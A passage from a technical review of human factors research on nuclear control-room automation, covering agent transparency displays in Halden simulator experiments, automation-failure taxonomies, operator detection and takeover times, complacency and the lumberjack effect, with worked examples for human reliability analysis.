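However, the crews' overall task performance was no different with the agent than without it, and they were worse at detecting events with it. Operators also had no clear strategy for what to do when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it.

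The detection finding came from comparing work with the agent to work without it, so it doesn't prove that the displays made detection worse. Handing the start-up to any agent could have had that effect, however it appeared on the screen. Jamieson did attribute the rise in trust to the displays. Crews trusted the automation more and liked what they saw, but their work showed no overall improvement.

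If a plant owner reports that crews find an agent display in a new control room clear and helpful, the report is evidence of the display's usability but does not establish that it improves performance. The Halden crews gave a similar report about displays that brought no measurable benefit to overall task performance.

### Why the benefit did not recur

Skraaning and Jamieson's warning is about the type of automation, and Jamieson gave a good argument for it in his talk. If designers treat automation as a machine, its weakness is opacity and the remedy is to make it visible, but if they treat it as an agent, the problem is its isolation from the crew, which they can fix by letting people direct it. By this reasoning, the displays addressed the wrong problem. The operators' complaint supports him, since they asked for more control rather than more information.

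The talk also listed ten requirements, from a 2004 paper by Gary Klein and colleagues, for automation that works as a member of a team. One is that it makes its status and intentions obvious. Others include being directable, reading signals about its teammates' intentions, negotiating and helping to manage attention. An agent that runs its program, stops and waits for someone to press "Continue" meets few of these requirements, even if it shows its plans more clearly.

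The crew's role also differs. An operator starting a pump by hand needs to know about an active interlock because it determines what to do next. An operator watching an agent start the same pump may have nothing to do next, so the information has no immediate use until the agent pauses, when it becomes vital. The Halden operators were unsure how to proceed at that point. The display showed that seal steam was the problem, but they also needed to know what they could safely do by hand and what state the agent required before it could continue.

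Results from other fields show that transparency can help people work with agents. van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found promising effects both when people responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised agents. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2025 paper, summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. These results make it hard to believe that transparency never works for agents, but procedure agents in control rooms could still be a special case, since nine of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review were military and only one was nuclear.

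A year after the article appeared, Skraaning and colleagues favoured display load as the explanation, citing the 2009 experiment as a case of overload and distraction. This claim goes further than a failure to find a benefit, because it means the displays did harm. It is plausible, since the crew had to follow two extra displays while still watching the plant, and it would also fit the poorer detection.

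However, the evidence Jamieson presented doesn't isolate the displays as the cause. He named no workload finding among the main results, and the operators praised the overview that supposedly distracted them, although people can enjoy a distracting display. To settle the matter, researchers would have to run the same agent with and without its displays and check whether operators missed plant events while looking at the agent. The laboratory's eye-tracking equipment would suit that check well.

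The layout of the information may matter more than the amount. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that results varied with how far transparency information was integrated into the displays people already used for their main task. The Halden designers had to choose whether to integrate the automation with the plant display or separate it, and crews in the third experiment got dedicated agent displays. An operator can read a note beside a pump, such as "waiting for inlet valve", at a glance, but has to search for the same note on another screen and connect it to the right pump. If this extra work explains the result, transparency could still help crews supervise a procedure agent, provided the information appears where they are already looking.

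Unfamiliarity probably contributed. Licensed operators have spent years with interlocks and controllers, so a display that reveals these adds detail to a system they already know. The start-up agent, its displays and the routine of pausing and continuing were all new. The operators lacked a strategy during pauses, as would be expected if they had not yet worked out how to share a start-up with the agent. Longer training might have produced the missing benefit.

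The display design was also new. In the 2002 account, the first explicit interface had no clear effect, but the next experiment succeeded. The 2009 agent displays may have been at the same early stage as that first interface. Jamieson's talk already listed what the team might let operators control next, including how much the agent did on its own, how fast it worked and how it handled errors. A second round of testing with those changes would have been a fairer test of transparent procedure automation.

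In addition to comparing displays, the researchers compared work with and without the agent and looked for signs that operators had lost track of the process. Each additional comparison leaves less data for the one about transparency. A hypothetical study in which eight crews each complete four scenarios has 32 runs. If half of them have no agent, only 16 can be used to compare agent displays. If half of those use an ordinary display, the comparison is between two sets of eight runs.

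Perhaps the displays did help and the experiment was too small to detect it. Suppose all eight crews try both displays, and the transparent one raises their scores by half a standard deviation of the crew-to-crew differences, a respectable gain. A standard test at the 5 percent level would detect that gain only about 23 percent of the time, a probability known as the study's power. Even a gain of a full standard deviation would go undetected in about a third of such studies. Finding no difference in a small simulator experiment is therefore weak evidence that a display is useless.

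Low power is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The study was sensitive enough to show worse detection and higher trust, and the component experiments, which were also limited to licensed crews, found benefits. If agent displays had an equally strong effect on performance, the study should have shown some trace of it, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

These explanations could all be true. The experiments cannot separate them because the type of automation changed together with the displays, the crew's experience of the system and the purpose of the study. A new experiment could separate at least two of them by showing both component-level automation and a procedure agent in two layouts, within the plant display and on a separate screen. If the agent display helped only within the plant display, the problem would be the layout. If it helped in neither layout, while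 the component display helped in both, Skraaning and Jamieson's caution about agents would have much firmer support.

Until someone runs such an experiment, it is safest to read the result narrowly. Operators liked the displays of one particular procedure agent but did not get the performance benefit that other crews had apparently gained from visible interlocks and controllers. An analyst has little reason to credit a similar display on a new plant without testing it. Penalising one because of this result would be equally wrong, since the result does not prove that the display is worthless.

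### Why a performance score is not an error probability

Analysts can't enter a better simulator score directly into a risk model. The score measures how much of a good response the crew completed, whereas the human error probability is the chance that the crew fails at the specific action being modeled.

In a hypothetical example, one crew notices that the standby pump has failed to start, starts it by hand and confirms the flow, but never tells the supervisor or finds out why the program stopped. Another crew notices the problem, reports it and finds the cause, but spends so long on the diagnosis that the steam generators run dry. Both crews complete three of the five items on the list and score 60 percent, but only the first crew's response is a success in the risk model.

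A display could therefore raise the average score from 60 to 75 percent without preventing any failures, for example by helping crews identify causes after they have restored cooling. It could also prevent a rare disastrous mistake while hardly changing the average. Analysts cannot use a fixed rate to convert points on the scale into a lower error probability.

Counting actual failures would avoid this problem but requires far more runs. In the earlier example, the analyst estimated the error probability at 0.05 with the poor display and the plant's owner wanted 0.01 for the new one. Suppose that a laboratory manages 40 runs with each, and treats every run as independent. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

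0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13 with the poor display, and 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 with the good one.

Having no errors in 40 runs would favour an error probability of 0.01 over 0.05, but it would also happen about one time in eight if the display made no difference and the probability were still 0.05. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the two with a standard test, the researchers would need roughly 280 runs with each display. They would actually need more, because runs by the same crew resemble one another. Many human error probabilities are well below 0.01, and detecting differences between them would take even more runs.

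Researchers at Halden use graded scores of crew performance because these vary from run to run even when every crew succeeds. A few dozen runs can therefore reveal a difference that would not show up in a count of failures. However, the analyst has to use judgement to infer fewer failures from better performance.

Crews in the simulator also have an advantage they would not have at work, because they know that they are in an experiment and that something is likely to go wrong. A crew in its fourth uneventful month of night shifts has no such warning and may not read a display that an alert operator would use well. The researchers can still compare two displays fairly, since both groups expect trouble, but they can't assume that the failure rate would be the same at the plant.

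Response time comes closest to a measure that analysts can use directly, because crews sometimes fail by doing the right thing too late. Suppose that crews with an ordinary display take an average of 20 minutes to start the standby pump, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and that times follow a normal distribution. If 30 minutes are available, about 2.3 percent of crews would run out of time. If a transparent display cut the average to 17 minutes without changing the spread, that figure would fall by nearly four-fifths, to about 0.5 percent.

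But that result depends on the slowest crews. If the display saves the typical crew three minutes but doesn't help a crew that has misunderstood the situation, the average time improves and the late failures remain. With eight or ten crews in an experiment, researchers can estimate the average reasonably well, but they may never see the one crew in forty that takes more than half an hour.

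## How operators notice that automation has failed

A crew can take over from failed automation only after someone notices the failure, and any delay in noticing leaves less time for the task. If the crew in the standby pump example needs twelve minutes to realise the automatic program has stopped, it has eighteen of its thirty minutes left to find the cause and start the pump.

Detecting an automation failure involves five steps. The automation departs from what the plant needs. This produces a cue, unless something masks it. An operator then has to look at the cue, compare it with the expected reading, and conclude that the fault is in the automation and not the equipment it controls. Transparency can help at each step, but a display that helps with one step may not help with the next.

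### What a display can add at each step

Transparency can sometimes let operators see, before the plant reacts, that the automation is departing from what the plant needs, though it can't prevent the departure. For example, a crew might be deliberately holding a water level low for a test when the controller is about to raise it to 50 percent. An operator who can see the controller's goal can catch the conflict before the valve moves.

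The cue is often weakest when the automation stops working. Aviation researchers distinguish active failures, in which an autopilot pushes the aircraft off course, from passive ones, in which it stops making corrections. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has reviewed older studies of autopilot failures. In one study, the longest delays followed a passive failure in the part of the autopilot that controls whether the nose points up or down. The stopped pump program is also a passive failure. A transparent display makes it visible with a message such as "Stopped at step 3 of 7". But if the computer that runs the program also drives the display and freezes, the screen may keep showing "Step 3 in progress" indefinitely.

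Operators have to look at a screen to notice a sign of failure on it. Suppose the sign is visible for ten minutes before damage occurs, and the operator checks that screen every thirty minutes. If the failure is equally likely to begin at any moment, the chance of seeing the sign in time is 10/30, or one in three. Adding detail to the screen doesn't change this figure. Designers can raise the chance by putting the information where operators already look, by adding an alert, or by making the sign appear earlier. If the sign appeared twenty minutes before the damage, the chance would be two in three.

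Operators can spot an abnormal reading only if they know what it should be. A valve that is 70 percent open looks normal unless the operator remembers that it should be 60 percent open at this power. The display can show the normal value. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that an interface should show what the automation is doing even when it performs as designed. His list for flight crews includes the automation's targets, its limitations in reaching them, the validity of its data and broader checks on whether its behaviour is reasonable. The last two guard against faults like the drifting level sensor, where everything calculated from the bad reading looks normal.

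An operator who notices a problem may still misidentify its cause. In a 1968 study that MITRE reviews, Vreuls and colleagues recorded pilots who misidentified the axis on which the autopilot had failed, switched off the wrong axis, or switched off the whole autopilot. A control room operator has to decide whether the fault is in the automation, the equipment or the instruments. Showing the automation's inputs and actions beside the state of the plant makes that decision easier, but the operator also needs at least one reading that doesn't depend on the suspected part.

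### A leak that the controller hides

The leak introduced earlier, between the feedwater valve and the steam generator, is hard to detect because the controller removes the most obvious cue. The following figures are invented. At steady power, the generator turns 48 kilograms of water into steam every second, and the valve has to be 60 percent open to replace that water. Each additional percentage point of opening adds 0.8 kilograms per second. The leak starts at zero and grows by 1 kilogram per second every minute.

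To keep the level at 50 percent, the controller opens the valve by another 1.25 percentage points each minute. It has 40 points to spare, which is enough to replace a leak of

40 × 0.8 = 32 kilograms per second.

The leak reaches that size after 32 minutes. From then on the valve is fully open and the generator loses water, slowly at first. After a further *t* minutes the total loss is

60 × *t*²/2 = 30*t*² kilograms.

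If the low-level alarm sounds when 3,000 kilograms are missing, it sounds ten minutes later, in minute 42. If the protection system shuts down the reactor when 7,500 kilograms are missing, the crew has less than six minutes between the alarm and the shutdown.

The ordinary display in this plant shows the water level and the word "Auto". The valve position is on another screen, without a normal value beside it. For the first 32 minutes, the level reads 50 percent, as expected, so even careful monitoring of it only gives operators more reason to believe that all is well. When the alarm sounds, the crew has to work out within minutes whether the problem is a leak, a failed controller, a blocked valve or a bad sensor.

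The transparent display shows the valve position beside its normal position for the current power and alerts the operator when the two differ by more than 10 points. This alert comes just after minute 8, about 34 minutes before the low-level alarm. The display also gives the operator a deadline by forecasting that the valve will be fully open in about 24 minutes.

None of this identifies the cause, because the valve would also open too far if it were partly blocked or if the level sensor's reading had drifted below the true level. The operator can distinguish these possibilities by checking the flow through the valve and a second, independent level sensor.

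| Cause | Flow through the valve | Second level sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Leak after the valve | Higher than the steam flow | Stays at 50 percent |
| Partly blocked valve | About the same as the steam flow | Stays at 50 percent |
| Main level sensor drifting low | Higher than the steam flow | Rises above 50 percent |

A display that showed only the controller's reasoning, such as "opening valve to restore level", would be accurate in all three cases, but operators could not use it to tell the cases apart.

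The alert would also miss the leak if it stopped growing at 5 kilograms per second, because the valve would settle at about 66 percent, too small a change to trigger the alert. Designers could lower the threshold to 5 points, but ordinary swings in power might then set off the alert several times a shift, and operators would learn to ignore it. Real plants have other ways to find a leak, including flow comparisons, humidity sensors and people who see water on the floor. These could help operators with the ordinary display notice the leak sooner, reducing the advantage of the transparent display.

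Automation has hidden faults from trained crews. In 2001, Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus, leaked fuel over the Atlantic and lost both engines before its pilots glided it to the Azores. Skraaning and Jamieson classify it as a case of automation camouflaging a component failure. They also cite Aeroflot-Nord Flight 821, in which the automation compensated for unusual control conditions until it disengaged. When automation disengages this way, the crew has to take over the controls and deal with the problem at the same time.

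### A taxonomy of automation failures

The level controller worked as designed, so by a narrow definition it never failed. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson reject that definition, along with definitions so broad that they count any human misconception about automation. Starting from aviation accidents, they developed a taxonomy with four groups of mechanisms, meaning characteristic ways in which equipment, software and people work badly together.

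| Group | What goes wrong | Example with the level controller |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses power, its hardware breaks or its program contains an error, so its output is missing or wrong | The controller's computer crashes and the valve stops moving |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as built but harms the plant, for example because it receives faulty input or hides a fault | The controller compensates for a leak until it runs out of capacity |
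| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design misleads operators, withholds what they need or blocks what they have to do | The controller switches to a slower mode without showing the change |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People set up, understand or use the automation wrongly, often because of poor training or usability | A technician enters a target of 55 percent instead of 50 |

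Skraaning and Jamieson treat only the first three groups as challenges that automation creates for people. In Skraaning's list of mechanisms, the systemic group also includes automatic systems that work against each other, automation that operates outside its intended conditions, and control logic with hidden weaknesses that spread problems through the plant.

The taxonomy lists poor transparency as a failure in its own right. One of the interaction breakdowns is automation whose responsibilities, goals, activities or effects are "unsuitably hidden from operators". A better display can therefore remove one kind of failure as well as help crews detect the others. An accident may involve several groups of failure. In the 737 MAX crashes, a bad sensor signal caused a systemic failure, and hiding the software from the pilots was an interaction breakdown.

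The boundaries between these categories are open to dispute. Van Paassen and colleagues (2024) proposed a different set and argued that operators care mainly about what the automation does for them, so they regard any loss of its support as a failure. That view is sensible for an operator dealing with a falling water level, but a researcher designing an experiment has more need to know whether the cause is a failed computer or a hidden leak, because the two produce different cues.

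Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies the Army's transparency model, raised a more serious objection for HRA. She pointed out that there is no evidence of how people's performance differs between the categories. Skraaning and Jamieson accept this in a rejoinder to fifteen commentaries. They sorted the mechanisms by shared characteristics, not by effects on operators. An analyst can use the taxonomy as a checklist to find failures that a risk model omits, but can't assign a higher error probability to an event merely because it is systemic.

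The evidence is missing partly because experimenters have mostly studied other failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and matched 93 automation failures to the taxonomy. Skraaning and Jamieson report that 82 of these involved automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode, and that only two of the studies used a systemic failure. Another commentator, Shayne Loft, conceded that most experiments, including his own, expose participants to a fixed number of randomly timed failures. Participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it. An experienced operator, by contrast, might well know that a controller performs poorly at low power and watch it more closely then.

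### The Halden experiments on systemic failures

Researchers at Halden have started to study systemic failures directly in HAMMSAT, a compact satellite of the main simulator laboratory with a single-unit version of Halden's small modular reactor simulator. In the 2024 talk cited earlier, Skraaning said that operators take part one at a time, using the interface and automatic functions that came with the simulator. His example scenario combines several mechanisms: the automation keeps working toward its set goals without detecting a fault in the process, its actions hide the fault, and different automatic systems work against each other.

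Skraaning and Jamieson want to find out how systemic failures affect operators' performance and plant safety. They will look for interventions to test, such as better displays, only if realistic simulator studies show that these failures cause operational safety problems. Because the researchers kept the simulator's original interface, a poor result would show that operators have trouble with these failures, but not, by itself, that a more transparent interface would help.

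Testing 24 operators individually gives 24 separate results, whereas testing them in crews of three gives only eight. It also shows what one person notices without prompting. But an HRA analyst has to estimate how likely a team is to miss a failure. If two operators each had a 30 percent chance of missing it, and they missed failures independently, both would miss it only 9 percent of the time. Operators who look at the same level reading are not independent, so the true figure is between 9 and 30 percent. Single-operator experiments can't show where in that range it falls.

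They may be closer to conditions in future plants. Vendors often cite greater automation as a reason for employing fewer operators in small reactors, but the Swedish regulator notes in its introduction to the report by Blackett and colleagues that no reliable operating data yet support this assumption.

The programme has run at least two experiments. IFE (2023) listed a report, *Operator Responses to Systemic Automation Failure*, for a meeting in September 2023, and IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024) lists a report on the second experiment. No results from either experiment were public as of early October 2026, so the programme has no public data on how often licensed operators notice a systemic failure, how long they take, or whether any change to the display helps them.

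The researchers seem not to have settled their view of transparency. At the same meetings, Jamieson gave a keynote in 2023 called *Should Automation Be Transparent? The Answer Isn't Clear*, and he and Skraaning presented *Reviewing and Rethinking Automation Transparency* in 2025.

### When instruments and controls degrade

A transparent display relies on the same sensors, computers and data links as the rest of the control room, all of which deteriorate. The U.S. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264, 2025) examines how this affects operators. Staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the NRC reviewed standards, experiments and plant events, and analysed how selected faults in a digital feedwater system would affect the displays and the crew. They use "degraded" for everything from a minor loss of function to complete failure,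 but exclude sabotage and cyberattacks.

They conclude that such degradation is "not uncommon" and can shut down a reactor or make equipment operate unexpectedly. They associate four kinds of trouble with different parts of the system:

- Degraded sensors and monitoring systems can leave operators with a poor understanding of the plant.
- Degraded automation can also impair that understanding, and make it harder to plan a response.
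- If automation fails, people may have to do its work by hand, which changes the crew's workload and teamwork.
- Delays and faults in communication systems can make operators' control actions unstable.

The last effect comes from delayed readings. If an operator opens a valve and the display takes twenty seconds to show the change, they may open it too far and then overcorrect by closing it too much. To detect this failure, they need to know how old the reading is. Displaying the time of the last update would help, but explaining the controller's reasoning would not.

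Sensor faults mainly affect the last step of detection. O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi (2010) warn in *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces*, an earlier version of the same work, that failing sensors can make it appear that a process disturbance has occurred. A crew may then try to correct a fault the plant doesn't have. In the feedwater example, a faulty level sensor that suddenly read 30 percent would indicate a serious loss of water, and the controller would respond as though the loss were real. The controller's logic would be clear and its action would follow from the reading, but the generator would overfill.

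O'Hara and colleagues wrote guidelines for displays that show the condition of the control system itself and the source and quality of the information. Much of what operators need to detect degraded equipment is therefore information about the data, such as "reading from one sensor, second sensor disagrees". Many definitions of transparency focus on goals and reasoning and give less attention to this kind of information.

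The NRC published this report in 2025, mainly to preserve knowledge, but the work is older. The report revises a 2010 version, and the NRC had already put the resulting guidance into its design review guidelines in 2020. NRC staff drew on existing evidence and ran no new experiment with crews. The report gives an HRA analyst good reasons to ask what happens to a display when its inputs fail, but its main findings don't include a measured increase in error probability.

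### Complacency

Operators are complacent when they check the automation less than its actual reliability justifies, usually because it has worked well so far. An operator who rarely checks a system is not necessarily complacent, because a crew with hundreds of readings to follow has to neglect most of them at any given moment, and it makes sense to neglect the most dependable systems. But operators judge dependability from experience, and a controller that compensates for a leak by opening a valve appears to work perfectly until the valve is fully open.

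People may keep relying on automation after it has visibly failed. MITRE (2021) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which the proportion of students using an automatic aid did not fall after the aid failed. When he repeated the work with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout the period of failure, despite their professional training.

Operators can also miss failures when they do the task by hand. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. According to MITRE, the pilots took longer to detect a failure on an axis they were controlling by hand than on one under automatic control, and the only failures they missed were on the manual axis. They may have compensated for the fault without realising it, much as the level controller compensates for one. However, a landing lasts minutes, so the pilots had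 no time to grow bored, as operators might during a control room shift of eight or twelve hours.

Complacency also leads people to treat the absence of an alarm as good news. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes this as an error of omission among people who use AI to review nuclear safety documents. The reviewer does nothing because the system has flagged nothing, and "silence is read as evidence" even where the system could not have detected the problem. The quiet low-level alarm during the first 42 minutes of the leak could lead operators to make the same mistake.

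Transparency could reduce complacency by giving operators something to check, or increase it by making the automation look competent. In a military experiment published in 2016, Julia Wright and colleagues tested how the amount of reasoning an agent displays affects complacency. Each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated area while watching for threats and communicating with headquarters. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes and was right 66 percent of the time. One group saw none of the agent's reasoning, a second saw its reasoning, and a third saw that reasoning in more detail.

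The group that saw the agent's reasoning performed better than the group that saw none, and was less inclined to accept its wrong suggestions. With a more detailed version of the reasoning, performance dropped and the inclination to accept wrong suggestions rose again.

Overload does not seem to be the cause, since Skraaning and colleagues include the team's 2016 work among the studies in which transparency had only weak and statistically insignificant effects on workload. Perhaps the added details were ambiguous, and participants who couldn't interpret them trusted the agent instead. If so, designers should check whether each added item would look different when the automation was wrong. In the leak example, the comparison with normal valve position would look different, but the message "opening valve to restore level" would not.

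Wright's participants also had advantages that a control room operator lacks. RoboLeader made mistakes often enough to give them reason to be suspicious, and they had to accept or reject each suggestion. The automatic program in the standby pump example fails once in a thousand demands, and most operators would never see it fail. The level controller moves the valve without the operator's approval, so nothing in the operator's routine requires them to consider whether the valve should move.

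## Taking over after automation fails

When the crew in the standby pump example realises that the automatic program has stopped, no water is flowing yet. The crew must now take over, which involves four tasks. They rebuild their understanding of the plant, including how much water the steam generators hold and how fast it is boiling away. They find out what the program has and hasn't done. Then they choose an action and carry it out in the time left.

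The first task is hardest for an operator who is out of the loop, meaning one who has lost track of the process because automation was controlling it. The second task hardly arises in manual work, because people usually know which steps they have done themselves. Suppose the pump program has seven steps. It opened the inlet valve in step 2 and stopped at step 3, which should have started the oil supply to the pump's bearings. A crew that thinks only the last step is missing will press "start" on the main pump, and an interlock will block it because there is no oil pressure. The crew must then also work out why the pump did not start, while the water runs down.

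A display that marks each step as done or not done would prevent this detour. It would help less in deciding whether to resume the program, finish the sequence by hand or use another pump, and it would not shorten the time a valve takes to open.

### The takeover as a timeline

In the earlier example, the crew noticed the stopped program after twelve minutes and had eighteen minutes left. The average times below for the rest of the work are invented.

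| Part of the takeover | Ordinary display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a picture of the plant | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Find out what the program did and left undone | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Choose an action | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Carry it out | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total | 14 minutes | 11 minutes |

An average crew finishes in time with either display, so the benefit lies with the slow crews. Suppose that the four parts have standard deviations of 1.5, 2, 1 and 1 minutes, and that a crew's speed in one part is unrelated to its speed in the others. The standard deviation of the total is then

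√(1.5² + 2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.9 minutes.

The transparent display saves crews three minutes on average. If the total times follow a normal distribution, this saving reduces the share of crews that fail by taking more than eighteen minutes from about 8 percent to 0.7 percent.

But the parts are probably related. A crew that has misread the plant will also take longer to work out what the program did and to decide how to respond. In the extreme case, where a crew that is slow in one part is equally slow in all of them, the standard deviations add up to 5.5 minutes. The share of crews that are late is then 23 percent with the ordinary display and 10 percent with the transparent one, so transparency reduces it by little more than a factor of two.

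The delay before anyone notices may matter more than either. If the crew with the transparent display notices after seventeen minutes, it has thirteen left, and about 24 percent of such crews finish too late even on the favourable assumption. IDHEAS-ECA also calculates the probability of running out of time by comparing the time needed with the time available.

### The lumberjack pattern

Many human factors researchers expect a takeover to be harder the more work the automation had been doing. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation should improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but it should also reduce operators' situation awareness, so that they do worse after a failure than operators who had less automation.

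The degree of automation rises when automation takes on a later stage of the work or does more within one stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A program that recommends starting a standby pump has a higher degree of automation than one that only points out low flow, and a program that starts the pump itself has a higher degree still.

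In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each study and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, −1 means that every increase went with a lower one, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

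| Outcome | Studies with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack idea predicts. The first is well supported, but the result for situation awareness is only just significant by the usual test, and the one for workload falls just short. These are rank correlations, which measure how consistently performance fell as automation increased but not how far it fell. An analyst therefore can't convert −0.34 into a multiplier on a human error probability.

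The pattern was much stronger in six studies where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In these studies, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better, and they advise designers to leave operators some part in the decision if a return to manual work is a serious concern. The advice is sensible but weakly supported, since only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure.

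Onnasch and colleagues also checked whether the way a display presented the automated process made a difference. They found no relationship, but they had too few studies to conclude that good displays don't help. NASA slides on the lumberjack idea make a stronger claim, proposing that transparency can reduce the problems after a failure by supporting situation awareness. That would fit the timeline above, where the display speeds up the first two parts of the takeover. The claim still needs to be tested with licensed crews.

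### Two experiments on automated procedures

Such crews hardly appear in the meta-analysis, which drew most of its data from students. In a talk about their growing doubts, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning compared the lumberjack idea with nuclear simulator experiments they had reanalysed. Two of these experiments, from 2002, varied how much of a procedure a computer handled for the operator.

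The first used the FITNESS simulator of the French utility EDF. Participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, as the lumberjack idea predicts (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, on situation awareness or on workload.

The two numbers in brackets after F are consistent with three levels of automation and only six participants, if each participant worked at every level. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as mostly engineers, although their summary table lists them as licensed operators. If they were mostly engineers, the experiment provides little evidence about professional operators. Either way, it could easily have missed a loss of performance after automation failed.

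The second experiment, discussed earlier for its effect on situation awareness, is the more important one. Eight licensed crews tested the pressure relief system in the Halden laboratory's boiling water reactor simulator, using manual procedures and three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a relief valve failed to close. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) describes the experiment, but the main results below come from the talk. They use partial eta squared, an effect size that is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in scores that is associated with the degree of automation.

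| Measure | With more automation | F value | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance and response time | No detectable effect | | |
| Workload | No detectable effect | | |
| Situation awareness | Better | F(3,63) = 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Cooperation between crew and automation | Worse | F(3,63) = 14.69 | 0.41 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop difficulty | More difficulty | F(3,63) = 5.12 | 0.20 |

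Better situation awareness is the opposite of what the lumberjack idea predicts, and the 2019 article puts it at the front of its case. It is also the least secure of the three effects, with a chance probability of 0.05. The effect size looks too large for its F value, because

(3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11.

The same formula reproduces the other two effect sizes in the table. The 0.30 apparently comes from a different test, a linear contrast, which Jamieson and Skraaning mention in a footnote to their earlier critique of the meta-analysis. A linear contrast is used specifically to detect a steady trend across the four levels. This is a legitimate test, but readers who take 0.30 as the overall effect will overestimate it.

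The last row supports the lumberjack idea, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge on their slide. Operators reported more trouble carrying out the procedure when the computer did more of it, but their task scores showed no corresponding decline.

In another nuclear experiment, Tao (2021) tested automated emergency procedures and found that, at a high level of automation, operators performed well with less mental workload but, as expected, had lower situation awareness. Studies of automated procedures in nuclear plants have therefore produced conflicting results on situation awareness, and much of the difference may come from how researchers measure it.

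### A search for operators who had lost track

In 2009, Halden researchers looked for the out-of-the-loop state itself in the start-up agent experiment, whose transparency displays were described earlier. An unfamiliar agent controlled the whole plant, so if a high degree of automation makes people lose track of what is happening, it should have done so here.

The researchers narrowed down the full set of performance data in stages. They looked for outliers among several signs, including lost situation awareness and poor task performance, using videos, simulator logs and post-run interviews. During each run, a process expert also pressed one button when the crew seemed to fall out of the loop and another when it seemed to be back in. Subject-matter experts then filtered the possible cases.

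This left 17 probable out-of-the-loop events, nearly 12 percent of the cases, against 127 cases in which the crew was in the loop. After experts examined the 17 one by one, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the loss of performance they had anticipated was absent.

The search was thorough for the cases it caught, and rechecking the 17 was a good precaution because a crew can perform badly for reasons unrelated to automation, such as an ambiguous alarm. But the search began with outlying poor scores, so it would have missed an operator who lost track during a quiet half hour when nothing tested them. It also didn't cover crews working by hand, where a similar search might have found just as many suspicious cases.

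The earlier finding that crews detected events less well with this agent is compatible with the result of the search, since an operator can miss an alarm and still understand the plant well. But "absent" is a strong word given that finding. A risk analyst counts a missed event as a failure whether or not the operator was out of the loop.

Even if the experts rejected all 17, the true rate could be high enough to matter in a risk model. If the 144 cases are independent, a true rate of 2 percent would produce no events about one time in twenty. The human error probability in the standby pump example was 0.01 at best, so 144 cases without a true event could not rule out an out-of-the-loop problem twice that size.

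### The dispute over realistic settings

Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the lumberjack idea came from simple laboratory tasks and that designers of complex plants shouldn't rely on it. Their critique of the meta-analysis lists the results of its four studies with non-students. More automation helped airline pilots in routine work. It made no difference for air traffic controllers on any measure, or for military personnel directing several drones. In the fourth study, military personnel working outside their own expertise did worse in routine work with more automation, the opposite of the prediction.

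This is a fair warning about the evidence, but it only weakly supports the opposite view. Of those four studies, only the one with air traffic controllers measured manual performance after the automation failed. One of the military studies had six participants, and the other had three per condition. Professionals may be less vulnerable than students, or the studies may have been too small to detect their vulnerability.

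Wickens and his co-authors answered in 2020. They agreed that the field needs more experiments with real operators, and they had five objections to the second 2002 experiment, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, set out as follows:

- The relief valve failed, while the procedure system went on working.
- The measure of situation awareness missed the most important part of it.
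- The Halden authors gave too little weight to the operators' own ratings.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a loss of performance.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve is the most serious. Wickens and colleagues would test the lumberjack idea by having the procedure system itself stop working or suggest a wrong step. A system that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, in which case a higher degree of automation should do no harm. Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves been unsure how to classify the result. Their earlier table listed the crews' performance under routine work, whereas the 2019 article treats it as performance after a failure.

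Their later work on systemic failures is partly a reply to this, and by that standard a broken valve beneath working automation is a realistic test. Which side an analyst should follow depends on the human failure event. The 2002 experiment has little bearing on the crew that has to start the standby pump, because that crew has lost its automation. The crew looking for a leak behind a working level controller is in a situation much closer to the one Halden tested.

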